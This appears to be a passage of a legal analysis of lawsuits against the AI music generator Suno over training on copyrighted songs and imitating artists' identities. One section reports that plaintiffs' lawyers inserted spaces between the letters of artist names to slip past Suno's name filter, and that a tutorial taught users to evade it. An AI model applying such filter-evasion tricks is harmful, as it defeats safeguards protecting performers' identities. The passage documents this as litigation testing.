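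404 Media found code that searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get vocals without instruments, which would be useful for teaching a model to sing or rap. The code alone doesn't prove that Suno wanted to copy particular performers, since a developer might want clean recordings just to make generated vocals sound more natural.

It is less clear how Suno obtained music from the other platforms. Suno told a court that it had respected "paywalls, password protections, and the like", but Music Business Worldwide notes that Deezer and Pond5 charge for access. Some of the Deezer audio may have come from the free 30-second previews that Deezer gives outside developers. If so, Suno would have copied less of those songs and might not have bypassed a paywall to get them. YouTube is therefore the stronger basis for the circumvention count, and two groups of plaintiffs in Massachusetts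 have already persuaded a judge that a similar claim is plausible.

### Proving that Suno copied the 269 songs

The published parts of the leak list platforms and totals but not individual songs. YouTube Music and Deezer offer Eminem's albums, and a company that collected millions of popular tracks would be unlikely to miss "Lose Yourself". Still, Eight Mile will eventually have to show which of its compositions Suno copied, including the obscure ones.

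This should be easier for a publisher than for a record company, because live versions and amateur covers of "Lose Yourself" also contain the composition, and a typed copy of the lyrics from Genius contains much of it. Any of these could support Eight Mile's claim, whereas a lyric sheet would not help a record company such as Universal.

Eight Mile could use audio fingerprinting to search Suno's files, as Universal and Sony did. Their search has probably already found many Eminem recordings, since his label belongs to Universal. But protective orders normally limit the use of confidential material in other lawsuits, so Eight Mile may have to request its own inspection. It would then need another way to find covers and lyrics that do not match a known recording.

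The code is not automatically unusable as evidence because someone stole it, since the American rule excluding illegally obtained evidence mainly restricts the government in criminal cases. Eight Mile would have to authenticate the files, most simply by asking Suno for the originals during discovery.

### Removing the names of writers and publishers

Eight Mile could support the rights-information count by citing Suno's public statement that it trained on "publicly available music files and related metadata". Suno evidently kept some of the information that came with the audio, so Eight Mile could argue that Suno knew how to preserve such data and chose to discard the parts that identified owners.

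Suno may reply that it did not remove anything. On a streaming site, a songwriter's name often appears on the page rather than inside the audio file, so downloading only the audio leaves the name in place. The statute covers information "conveyed in connection with" copies of a work, which could include text on the page, but it is less clear that leaving the text behind counts as removing it.

The count also depends partly on fair use. In June 2025, two days after ruling that Meta's training on books was fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the authors' rights-information claim. He reasoned that Meta could not have removed the information to hide infringement if its training did not infringe. If the judge in the Eight Mile case agreed, a fair use victory for Suno would probably defeat two of the three counts, leaving only the circumvention count.

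### The "Lose Yourself" output

The Source reports that a prompt on Suno's platform produced the track with the words of "Lose Yourself", but press accounts do not quote the prompt or name the model.

If the person who made the track typed in Eminem's lyrics, their presence in the song is little evidence of what Suno trained on. Universal and Sony's 2024 tests had this weakness, and GEMA avoided it by suing only over the music. If the person gave only a description and Suno supplied the lyrics, the track is much stronger evidence, because Suno is very unlikely to produce all the words of "Lose Yourself" by coincidence.

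Even then, the words might not have come from Suno's music model. *Rolling Stone* reported in 2024 that Suno used ChatGPT to write lyrics for users who did not provide their own. Lyrics from a separate language model would be evidence of what that model had learned rather than which recordings Suno had trained on. Suno could still be liable for generating and distributing a song that contained them.

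The model version matters because Suno retired all its older models on 9 September 2026, two months before Eight Mile sued. Examples from those models could support a claim for past damages but would be weaker grounds for a court order against the current service. Lyrics produced by v6 would be harder for Suno to explain, because it says it trained that model on licensed music and user data.

Suno can also argue that the user, not the company, made the copy. The federal appeals court for the western states held in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) that a company directly infringes only if its own conduct directly causes the copying. Running an automatic system that responds to users may not be enough. The Munich judges rejected a similar argument because GEMA's prompts had not supplied the melodies. A California judge might be more receptive to the argument if the user had pasted in a song's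 full lyrics.

Eight Mile also objects to tracks that users made to resemble Eminem by describing his flow, cadence and production. Copyright can protect a particular sequence of rhythms, but not a general way of rapping. Such tracks may show that Suno's filters are easy to get around, but they do not establish infringement unless they also repeat protected words or music.

### The 108 additions in November

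Eight Mile amended its complaint about two weeks after filing it. Federal rules generally allow one early amendment without the judge's permission, so Eight Mile avoided the dispute that Universal and Sony faced when they tried to expand their case after nearly two years.

Accounts differ on what the amendment added. Klein describes the additions as 108 more songs that Suno allegedly used for training. According to Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026), they are 108 examples of songs that Suno generated, with lyrics or musical elements traceable to 26 copyrighted works.

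Zazoom's version is more likely to be right, because Klein also reports that the damages figure did not change. If Eight Mile had added 108 compositions and claimed the same amount for each as before, its demand would have risen by about $19 million. Adding examples of outputs that resemble songs already in the case would not have raised the demand.

On that reading, Eight Mile now has an average of about four outputs for each of the 26 works. Repeated matches are better evidence than a single one because they make an accidental resemblance less likely. But the 108 outputs don't show how often Suno repeats Eminem's songs, since Eight Mile may have selected them from a larger set. GEMA, for example, ran one prompt 176 times and submitted a single result.

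The 26 works are also less than a tenth of the 269 in the case. For the rest, Eight Mile will probably have to rely on the copies Suno made for training. A model that reproduces "Lose Yourself" has probably trained on it many times, because the internet is full of copies, covers and lyric pages. A lesser-known album track could have been in the same training data even if no prompt makes the model reproduce it.

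### Eminem's voice

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Eminem has transferred control of his identity to the plaintiffs. That is probably why their amended complaint mentions his voice and likeness but makes no separate claim over either.

Klein reasonably interprets the passage as evidence about training. If Suno can produce a convincing imitation of Eminem, it has probably trained on recordings of him, which also contain compositions. But the inference is fairly loose. Eight Mile controls Eminem's early catalogue, and other publishers may own his many later songs. A model could have learned his voice from those songs, or from the many people who imitate him online. The imitation therefore supports the general claim that Suno copied Eminem's music, but it doesn't show which of the 269 songs Suno used.

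The accusation may also affect how a judge or jury sees Suno's conduct. Eight Mile wants the maximum award, which requires wilful infringement. A recognisable imitation makes Suno look less like a company that neutrally collects musical patterns. Suno can object that voices are irrelevant to a copyright case.

### How the claim reaches $47.7 million

Entangled Text's *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher file separate* (2026) puts the total at roughly $41 million, a third figure alongside $40.35 million and $47.7 million. All three match the legal maximums for 269 songs, depending on which counts are included.

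| Counts included | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement | 269 × $150,000 | $40,350,000 |
| Infringement and circumvention | 269 × ($150,000 + $2,500) | $41,022,500 |
| All three | 269 × ($150,000 + $2,500 + $25,000) | $47,747,500 |

Applying the formula for the highest total to the 859 compositions in the Presley case gives about $152 million. Together the two cases would come to about $200 million, consistent with the "hundreds of millions" in statutory damages that Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* mentions.

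If Eight Mile won on all three counts for every song but received only the ordinary minimum damages, it would get $928,050. If Suno defeated the infringement and rights-information counts by proving fair use, Eight Mile could get at most $672,500 for 269 acts of circumvention, which might not cover its legal fees. Eight Mile could try to count several acts of circumvention per song, but it would need evidence that Suno downloaded the songs more than once.

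### Suno's denials

Suno did not immediately comment on the November lawsuits, according to The Express Tribune. Suno has said in general that its training is lawful. Eight Mile calls the company's public denials of infringement "false" in its amended complaint.

After the leak, Suno said it does not use artists' names as a category of training metadata. That could be true of its current models even if an older one had learned to associate names with voices. The labels' 2024 test with the words "bill haley comets" suggests that at least one older model responded to a performer's name. A model can also learn a performer's voice without the name, if descriptions such as "fast, nasal Detroit rap" often accompany that performer's recordings.

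When Jason Isbell and other musicians sued, Suno said it exists to help people make original music, "not to trade on anyone's name", Complete Music Update reported. If Suno's block on prompts for specific artists and songs works as described, it should stop a user from asking for "Lose Yourself" by name. It might not stop a prompt that contains the song's lyrics or describes its sound. The screening would also help Suno's defence more if it was in place when the plaintiffs made their examples.

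### The publishers' lyrics case against Anthropic

An older lawsuit in the same federal district may give an early sign of how its judges view AI and song lyrics. The plaintiffs, Concord, Universal's publishing business and ABKCO, own compositions, as Eight Mile does. They sued Anthropic in October 2023, accusing it of training the chatbot Claude on their lyrics. They filed in Tennessee, and the case moved to California in 2024.

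Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025 to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued. In October 2025 she let the publishers pursue a rights-information claim, which alleged that Anthropic chose a tool for extracting text from web pages because it was better at removing copyright notices. Similar evidence that Suno deliberately discarded owners' names could strengthen Eight Mile's own rights-information claim.

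Lee considered fair use at a daylong hearing in October 2026. She seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. These remarks were not rulings, and judges often test arguments they later reject.

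The distinction between kinds of output could matter a great deal to Eight Mile. A song that combines fragments of several Eminem lyrics might qualify as a mash-up, but a complete copy of "Lose Yourself" would not. If Lee decides that some outputs are fair and others are not, Suno may ask for Eight Mile's 108 examples to be sorted the same way, which could leave only some of them supporting the claim.

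A decision that Anthropic's training was fair use would help Suno. Eight Mile could accept much of that ruling and still argue that Suno harms the market for its compositions, since Suno produces finished songs and most people do not use Claude as a substitute for listening to music. A ruling against Anthropic would be more troubling for Suno, which would struggle to show that a song generator competes less with songwriters than a general chatbot does.

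More cases against Anthropic are pending. Concord and other publishers filed another lawsuit in the district in January 2026 (Concord Music Group, 2026). Round Hill has also sued the company, and the Presley plaintiffs are suing it over 274 songs. The losing side in any of these cases could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, whose decision on fair use would bind the judge hearing Eight Mile's lawsuit.

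Suno might try to avoid that by asking to move Eight Mile's case to Massachusetts. Its headquarters and many of its likely witnesses are there, and Judge Saylor already knows its technology from the labels' case. Eight Mile could respond that it is entitled to choose where to sue and that YouTube, whose protections are central to the circumvention count, is based in California. If the case moved, First Circuit precedent on fair use would apply instead, and the court could consider a ruling about Anthropic but would not have to follow it.

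## Musicians' class actions over copyright and identity

Many musicians whose songs Suno may have copied have no major label or large publisher to sue for them. Some have turned to class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone with a similar claim. The country singer Tony Justice filed one over copyright in June 2025, and Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed one over identity on 31 August 2026. Both cases are in the federal court in Massachusetts, where Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV has Justice's and Judge Angel Kelley has Isbell's. Both are still proposed class actions, because a judge must approve a class before the plaintiffs can represent anyone else.

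### Justice's claims over songs and recordings

Justice is a full-time truck driver whose song "Last of the Cowboys" has had more than 8 million streams, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. He is suing with his label, 5th Wheel Records, and his publisher, My Heartland Publishing. *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (Saylor, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs hold copyrights in both compositions and recordings. They can therefore object if Suno repeats one of their melodies in newly generated sounds, whereas Universal and Sony cannot in their case over recordings.

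The proposed class covers independent artists, songwriters and producers whose music has appeared on streaming services since 1 January 2021. The plaintiffs say that the major labels' lawsuit left these musicians out and that a settlement of that case would not pay them. The plaintiffs seek up to $150,000 per infringed work.

Suno asked Saylor to dismiss three of the four counts, and he ruled on 20 August 2026.

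| Count | Law | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copyright Act, section 106(1) | Suno copied songs to train its model | Continues (Suno did not challenge it) |
| 2 | Copyright Act, section 106(2) | Suno's outputs are unauthorised adaptations | Continues |
| 3 | Section 1201(a)(1) | Suno bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher | Continues |
| 4 | Tennessee Consumer Protection Act | Unfair competition | Dismissed |

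Count 2 was the hardest question. Suno (2025) argued in a brief that the musicians had to identify specific outputs similar to one of the eight works they are suing over. They had not done so, although anyone can use Suno. Instead, they supplied about 100 outputs that resembled other people's songs and pointed to remarks by Suno's chief executive about the model's ability to replicate real artists.

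Saylor held that plaintiffs do not always have to produce an infringing output this early. He reasoned that if Suno's model has generated close copies of other songs, it has plausibly generated close copies of the plaintiffs' songs. He added that whether Suno had ever made such a copy was a separate question from whether the musicians could get one from it now.

An infringement claim over an output normally requires comparing two songs, and Musicologize's *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It* criticises the ruling for letting the musicians proceed with only one. The objection has some force because models are more likely to memorise songs that appear many times in their training data, so an output that resembles a famous hit is weak evidence that Suno can reproduce an independent artist's album track. Saylor had to decide only whether the allegation was plausible, and left proof until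 after discovery.

A federal court in New York had reached the opposite result in May 2026, in what appears to be Justice's companion case against Udio. It dismissed the adaptation claim but let the circumvention claim continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). Bloomberg Law says that lawsuit concerns recordings, so section 114(b) may explain some of the difference.

On count 3, Saylor followed the ruling he had made two days earlier in the labels' case. On count 4, the musicians told the court that they had cited the Tennessee statute by mistake and had meant to claim unfair competition under Tennessee common law. The count failed because, Saylor replied, they could not amend their complaint in a brief. He did not decide Suno's argument that federal copyright law displaced the Tennessee claim, which the musicians had not answered.

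Justice may next have difficulty getting a class approved. In *Bartz*, the lawyers could match Anthropic's pirated files to a list of registered books. Suno's training files are harder to match to independent musicians. The labels' experts identified recordings by audio fingerprint, but that works only for music already in the fingerprint company's database. Many independent musicians also never register their copyrights, which would normally prevent them from claiming statutory damages.

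### Woulard and The American Dollar

Songwriter David Woulard and other independent artists sued Suno and Udio in Illinois in October 2025. They combined copyright claims with claims under the state's publicity and biometric privacy laws. Isbell sued over identity alone ten months later. Combining the claims gives the artists more ways to win, but it also makes it easier for Suno to argue that the identity claims are really copyright claims.

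The American Dollar, an instrumental duo from New York, has also sued Suno. Most tests of Suno's outputs have started with someone entering a song's lyrics, so it could be argued that the words shaped the tune, but that argument doesn't apply to music without lyrics.

### Isbell's theory that Suno indexes musicians by name

Isbell's case contains no copyright claim. He sued with David Lowery, who sings in Camper Van Beethoven and Cracker; the Texas blues musician Guy Forsyth; and Ed Calle, a saxophonist who has played on more than 1,700 albums. In *Class Action Complaint*, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) call Suno a "name-indexed" platform. A streaming service uses a musician's name to find that person's music, but they allege that Suno uses the name as a "retrieval key" that activates what the model has learned about the person.

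The musicians accuse Suno of taking their identities in two ways. During training, it allegedly extracted the traits that make each musician recognisable, such as timbre, phrasing and vibrato, and linked them to the musician's name. It then allegedly sold a service that responds to those names. The musicians say Suno could have trained its model on descriptions of sound without using names.

The first allegation depends heavily on inference. The plaintiffs acknowledge that public information does not reveal all of Suno's steps, so they describe how similar systems work. Suno says it does not use artists' names as a category of training data. Discovery could settle this fairly directly by showing whether the text that Suno paired with each audio file included the performer's name.

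### The tests with artists' names

The plaintiffs' lawyers typed musicians' names into Suno with no other instructions. They put a space between the letters of some names to get past Suno's filter. The complaint describes dozens of results, including these:

| Prompt | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Ed Calle" | v5 | Two Latin jazz songs, with an image of a saxophone and palm trees |
| "buddy guy" | v5.5 | "Stone Blues in My Shoes", a slow electric Chicago blues |
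| "The Chicks" | v5 | "Tailgate Dust", country pop with a fiddle and female harmonies |
| "Maria Schneider Orchestra" | v5.5 | "North Wind Charts", orchestral jazz |
| "t o m w a i t s" | v5.5 | "Tin Cup Psalm", blues rock with what the plaintiffs hear as Waits's growl |
| "m i c h a e l j a c k s o n" | v5 | Two songs called "Glovebox Moonwalk", with an image of a white glove |

Another example is "Paper Bell", a song in Isbell's style, according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026).

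These tests avoid a weakness in the labels' 2024 experiments, because the lawyers did not supply lyrics, a decade or a genre. They are good evidence that some part of Suno's system recognised the names, because a random string of words would not reliably produce Latin jazz for Calle and Chicago blues for Guy.

They are much weaker evidence that the music model learned anyone's voice. Suno has used a separate language model to write lyrics, and a language model trained on text about Michael Jackson can mention the moonwalk and the glove without being trained on his singing. The language model could also turn "Ed Calle" into "Latin jazz with saxophone" and pass only that description to the music model. Suno says it does something similar when it blocks a name, replacing "Duran Duran" with "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock", according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing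 First Amendment* (Klein, 2026).

The Waits and Guy examples matter more because the plaintiffs say the vocals resemble the men's voices. Suno described the singing in an earlier Waits output as "half-sung, half-growled". But many blues singers growl, so the plaintiffs would need evidence that ordinary listeners take the voice for Waits's. A listening test could compare the Waits songs with outputs from a prompt that described gravelly blues without naming him. If listeners identified Waits far more often when the prompt included his name, it would be hard to argue that Suno was using the name only as shorthand for a genre.

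The plaintiffs also interpret Suno's filter as an admission. When a user types "taylor swift" without spaces, a message explains that Suno does not reference artists directly and offers styles such as country pop instead. They say this proves Suno knows whom the user means. But a filter can do this with only a list of names, and a company that wanted to prevent imitation would need such a list.

A different test shows how somebody might use these songs commercially. Suno's paying subscribers can save the vocals from a song and reuse them. The lawyers saved the vocals from a track they had made by typing "The Chicks", then got Suno to sing an old Ford advertising jingle and one for Popeyes chicken in the same style. They probably chose Ford because Bette Midler's case against the company is the leading one on imitating a singer's voice.

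### Publicity claims under 15 sets of laws

The complaint has 17 counts under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. Most rest on the right of publicity, which varies widely among them. Illinois protects any attribute that identifies someone to an ordinary viewer or listener. The Massachusetts count concerns the use of names and does not mention voices. The plaintiffs acknowledge that Ohio and Texas may require proof that a person's identity already had commercial value, and that Florida may cover only uses that directly promote something. The right lasts 25 years after death in Puerto Rico, 40 in Florida and 70 in Hawaii.

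These differences could make the claims difficult to try together. A judge normally approves a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh the individual ones. As a fallback, the plaintiffs have proposed that the court first decide for everyone whether Suno took their identities without consent, and deal later with each state's other requirements.

The class actions define most of their groups by whether Suno has accepted a musician's name as a prompt. Anyone can run this test, and it covers session players and other little-known performers, but it may include too many people. If Suno accepts "Guy Forsyth" because its filter does not recognise the name, that alone does not prove it is exploiting his identity.

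The plaintiffs must also show that Suno used the identities commercially. In Illinois, this means a "public use or holding out" of a person's identity to sell, advertise or raise money for something. A model's training is not public, so the plaintiffs rely partly on Suno's marketing. They say Suno pays commissions to people who make online tutorials, including one who taught viewers how to imitate particular artists despite the filter. They also allege, without direct evidence so far, that Suno demonstrated the feature to investors.

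The musicians have some support from *Lehrman v. Lovo*, in which two voice actors sued a company that sold AI clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let their publicity claims continue, finding the clones' use in tutorials and investor presentations sufficient at that stage. Lovo had allegedly cloned two identifiable people, which makes the case simpler than one about a model trained on millions of recordings.

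The plaintiffs' broadest precedent is *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game board. The federal appeals court for the western states held that Samsung could have violated the rights of the television presenter Vanna White, even though the advertisement used neither her name nor her face. Isbell's lawyers argue that a song, description and image can together evoke a musician in the same way. However, Samsung deliberately chose White for its joke, and Suno can argue that it never chose any particular musician.

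### Voiceprints under Illinois law

One count is brought under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act rather than publicity law. The act requires companies to get a person's informed written consent before they collect a voiceprint, and to publish a policy on how long they will keep it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or for their actual losses if those are greater.

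The musicians allege that Suno created voiceprints when it converted recordings into the compact codes it uses for training. According to Isbell and colleagues, such systems reduce 48,000 measurements of a sound wave per second to about 150, with no difference most listeners would notice. The codes must therefore preserve features of the singer's voice, such as its resonances, pitch movements and breathing. The plaintiffs argue that labelling these codes with the singer's name produced the same kind of voiceprint a bank uses to recognise a customer over the phone.

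The violation would have been complete when Suno stored the codes, so this claim does not depend on the songs Suno later generated. It resembles the labels' claim over training copies in that respect, but it belongs to the singer rather than the recording's owner.

The plaintiffs' best evidence is Suno's consent form, which requires users who upload their voices to agree to the processing of "voice-related data that may be considered biometric information". Suno evidently thought the Illinois law or a similar one might cover its software. The form is not an admission that the law applies, because a cautious lawyer would recommend it even to a company that believed the law did not.

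The comparison with a bank is less convincing. A bank's system separates the characteristics that stay the same when a person speaks from those that change. Suno's codes describe a whole recording, including the drums and guitars, and are meant to reproduce sound. If preserving a voice in digital form were enough, an ordinary MP3 with a singer's name on it could be a voiceprint. The plaintiffs can answer that the law applies to any voiceprint, regardless of why a company made it. They would still need an expert to show that Suno's codes can identify a singer across different songs.

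Another problem is that the Illinois law generally applies only if the relevant events happened primarily and substantially in Illinois. The complaint alleges that they did, because class members live there and made many of their recordings there. But it also says that Suno directed every act in the case from its Massachusetts headquarters, in order to establish that Massachusetts was the right place to sue. Suno is likely to quote that passage in its defense.

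Illinois also amended the law in 2024 to allow at most one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method. The plaintiffs say each new model brought further violations, but the amendment may prevent them from recovering damages separately for each one.

### Suno's motion and the November order

Suno asked Kelley to dismiss Isbell's case on 3 November 2026. Its lawyers wrote that there was "nothing unlawful" about using a musician's name to describe a sound, and compared a prompt to a producer's request that a band play with more of a Jason Isbell vibe. They argued that the First Amendment protects such use and that copyright law displaces the state-law claims.

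A user who types a name has a strong free speech argument, but Isbell is suing the company that sells the response. California courts ask whether the defendant has added enough creative expression to make something more than an imitation of a celebrity. A state appeals court rejected that defence in *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), over a video game in which lifelike versions of the band performed songs. Suno's songs may be further from the real performers than those characters were, but its defence becomes weaker the closer an output is to a recognisable person. The plaintiffs say their case does not depend on how good the imitations are, which could make this defence easier for Suno.

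Advertising is riskier for Suno because using a real person's name to promote a product is much closer to a traditional right-of-publicity case than a name in a user's prompt. Klein reports that Suno withdrew an advertisement featuring the singer Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it.

On 24 November, the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add 16 musicians and estates, for a total of 20. The new plaintiffs include The Chicks, the techno producer Carl Craig, and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Kelley denied Suno's motion the next day "in light of the new filing".

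Kelley's reason suggests that she was only disposing of an outdated motion, although the headline makes this sound like a victory for the musicians. An amended complaint replaces the original, so she no longer needed to rule on Suno's objections to the first one. Her order covered the motion as a whole and apparently did not approve any individual claim. Suno can file a new motion with the same arguments. In Justice's case, by contrast, Saylor considered the disputed copyright and circumvention claims in his August ruling and gave reasons for letting them continue.

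The amendment addresses Suno's objection that the first four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of dead musicians. The new complaint adds the two estates and living plaintiffs from ten more states, who together with the original four would cover all 14 states.

It also covers v6, which Suno says it trained on licensed music and user data. The plaintiffs allege that v6 still accepts their names. "Franz Nicolay" produced folk-punk with an accordion, and "Willie Colón" produced trombone salsa whose lyrics included his name with the accent. Suno says its current models convert artists' names into general descriptions of music. That could explain the trombone but not the lyrics, because Colón's name must have reached at least the part of the system that wrote them.

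### The two-part test for pre-emption

Pre-emption may determine how much of Isbell's case reaches trial. Congress wanted one national copyright system, so section 301 of the Copyright Act displaces state laws that grant equivalent rights. A state claim is pre-empted only if it meets both parts of a test.

The first part, on subject matter, requires the claim to be about a work fixed in a lasting form, such as a song or a recording, that falls within the general categories copyright covers. The work itself does not have to qualify for protection. A claim over an unoriginal tune could still fail, because otherwise states could restrict material that Congress deliberately left free for anyone to use.

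The second part asks whether the state right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing a work. Courts usually look for an extra element that makes the state claim different in kind, and a broken promise of secrecy is generally enough. Requiring that the defendant acted knowingly generally doesn't suffice, because it changes how blameworthy the copying was but not what the claim is about.

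The test is hard to apply to voices because a voice is not a work, but people usually know a famous singer's voice through recordings, which are works.

### The voice cases from Midler to Laws

Midler's case established that copyright does not cover a voice. The court held that a voice is not fixed in the way a recording is, and called it "more personal than any work of authorship".

The same court confirmed this in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Tom Waits refused to appear in advertisements, so Frito-Lay hired a singer to imitate him in a radio commercial for Doritos. A jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the use of his voice, and the court upheld both. The court explained that he was suing over the imitation of his voice, not the copying of a song or recording.

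*Laws v. Sony Music* (2006) came out differently. Debra Laws recorded "Very Special" for Elektra, which released it in 1981 and later licensed a sample to Sony for a Jennifer Lopez song. Laws sued over the use of her voice. This time the song used the singer's original recording rather than an imitation, and the court held that copyright law displaced her claim. Her objection was really to how Sony had used a recording she did not control.

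Oddly, these cases mean that a singer may be able to stop a convincing imitation of her voice but not the licensed use of a recording of it. This is because copyright already governs the recording and lets its owner license it. If every performer could veto that licence through state law, the copyright would be worth much less.

Courts still disagree about when copyright law displaces a publicity claim. In July 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles held that it displaced a model's claim against Roc Nation, which had photographed her for a swimwear campaign. She alleged that she had agreed to appear on social media but not on billboards. Tushnet (2026) doubts the ruling in *court finds ROP claim preempted where model initially consented*. By contrast, the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a similar claim in *Toney v. L'Oréal* (2005), where the company had kept a model's photograph on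 its packaging after her permission expired.

### Greene v. Google

The most similar decision on AI came five days before the Roc Nation ruling. David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google in a California state court, saying that the male voice in its NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcasts, imitates his. Google (2026) moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Greene had accused the company of copying his programmes, training on them and creating a competing product, and had asked the court to declare the "infringement" wilful.

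Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent Greene's case back to state court on 23 July 2026. He held in the *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) that Greene's claims were about the voice NotebookLM produced, not the recordings that may have gone into it, and that copying was only a possible means of imitating him. Google argued that *Midler* did not apply because it involved a human impersonator, but Breyer found that its rule covered voice imitation in general.

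The ruling is encouraging for Isbell but limited. Google had to prove that the case belonged in federal court, and Breyer had to resolve doubts in Greene's favour. He decided only the first part of the pre-emption test and did not consider whether Greene had otherwise stated a valid claim. He also wrote in a footnote that a claim based on copying itself would be pre-empted. Isbell filed in federal court, so Suno does not face the presumption that helped Greene, and Kelley does not have to follow a California judge's ruling.

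### Is Isbell suing over voices or copying?

Greene said ordinary listeners believed the voice was his. Isbell and the other plaintiffs say their case does not depend on any output resembling a particular recording, and that Suno is liable even where its imitations are poor. This protects them if Suno's songs do not sound much like them. It also makes their case less like *Midler* and *Waits*, in which people mistook the imitation for the real singer.

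The claim that Suno took the musicians' identities during training is the most vulnerable to pre-emption. Suno could learn about Isbell's singing only by copying and analysing recordings, and the footnote in *Greene* suggests that copying alone will not support a state claim. The musicians reply that Suno learned something that runs through all of a singer's performances and is not fixed in any one of them. They say their claim would be the same if every recording were in the public domain. This argument distinguishes them from Laws, who complained about one sample, but it would let a state restrict how people study recordings that federal law leaves free to copy.

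The plaintiffs also argue that their rights cannot be equivalent to copyright because different people own and license the two. *Laws* is an obstacle to that argument because Laws did not own the recording of "Very Special" either, and copyright law still displaced her claim. The plaintiffs further argue that Congress preserved state laws protecting people, but the provision they rely on covers only subject matter outside copyright, so this argument works only if they win the first part of the test.

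The musicians' claims over names seem safer. Copyright does not protect a name, and Suno can respond to a name without copying a song. The main dispute over these claims is whether Suno uses the names itself or merely lets its customers use them.

Suno's best argument is that Congress chose not to protect musical style, and that Isbell's case would create "a shadow state law IP regime". This argument does not depend only on the two-part test, because federal law can displace a state law that interferes with its purposes even if section 301 does not. Section 114(b) allows people to imitate a recording, and a broad publicity right could remove that freedom. The plaintiffs say they claim no genre or style, yet most of their examples consist of a genre, some typical instruments and a suitable picture. If that were enough, any country-pop song with a fiddle and female harmonies might raise the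 question of whether it uses The Chicks' identity.

*Midler* offers a partial answer. The judges knew that copyright law permits soundalike recordings, but they still allowed Bette Midler to sue because Ford had deliberately imitated a distinctive, widely known voice to sell something. A claim limited to recognisable voices would leave musicians and AI companies free to use a style. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), the voice actors' copyright claims over clones of their voices failed because the clones were new recordings that only mimicked them. Their publicity claims were therefore not just another way to enforce federal copyright.

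If Suno's codes qualify as voiceprints, the voiceprint count may survive pre-emption more easily than the claim that Suno extracted musicians' identities. Copyright law has no equivalent of the duties to get a singer's written consent before measuring her voice and to publish a schedule for deleting the measurements. Suno can still argue that analysing a recording is just another use of a copy.

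## The Elvis Presley lawsuit over songs and voice

The companies that control Elvis Presley's identity and songs sued Suno in the Northern District of California (No. 3:26-cv-13398), combining claims over his voice with copyright claims over 859 compositions. Jason Isbell and his fellow musicians did not include copyright claims in their case against Suno.

The Presley plaintiffs also rely on different evidence from Isbell's. They have submitted Suno songs in which, they allege, anyone would recognise Presley's voice. Isbell argues that Suno's model has learned musicians' identities and responds to their names, however good the imitations are. Vermeer (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, calls the Presley case "narrower and more concrete".

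### The plaintiffs and their five counts

The main plaintiff, Elvis Presley Enterprises, is a unit of the licensing company Authentic Brands Group, according to Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*. News reports often call it the Presley estate. Presley's daughter, Lisa Marie, sold 85% of the business in 2005, and Authentic acquired the rights in 2013. Elvis Presley Enterprises and a related company, ABG EPE IP ("the Elvis companies"), are suing over his identity. The other plaintiffs are publishers, trusts and individuals with rights in compositions, according to Hetzscholdt's *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno*.

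Presley wrote very few of his hits. Otis Blackwell, for example, wrote "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up", which are both in the lawsuit. Sony owns most of Presley's recordings and is suing Suno separately.

Many of the 859 compositions have no connection with Presley. They include "Let's Twist Again", a 1961 hit for Chubby Checker, and hundreds of other songs controlled by a second group of plaintiffs. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) calls this group the Raleigh plaintiffs, after Raleigh Music Publishing. The Presley rights holders listed 274 of his songs when they sued Anthropic in October. If those are also the Presley songs in this case, the other 585, about two thirds of the total, are other people's music.

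| Count | Law | Allegation | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Suno exploits Presley's identity, distributes imitations of his voice and supplies the means to make them | The Elvis companies |
| 2 | Tennessee's common-law right of publicity | Suno took a valuable part of his identity | The Elvis companies |
| 3 | Copyright Act | Suno copied compositions for training and in its outputs | The publishers and other song owners |
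| 4 | Section 1201 | Suno bypassed technical protections | Probably the song owners |
| 5 | Section 1202 | Suno removed or altered rights information | Probably the song owners |

Published accounts do not specify which plaintiffs bring the last two counts. Both laws protect copyrighted works, so the song owners are the most likely plaintiffs. Eight Mile Style makes the same three federal claims.

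### How Tennessee came to protect dead celebrities

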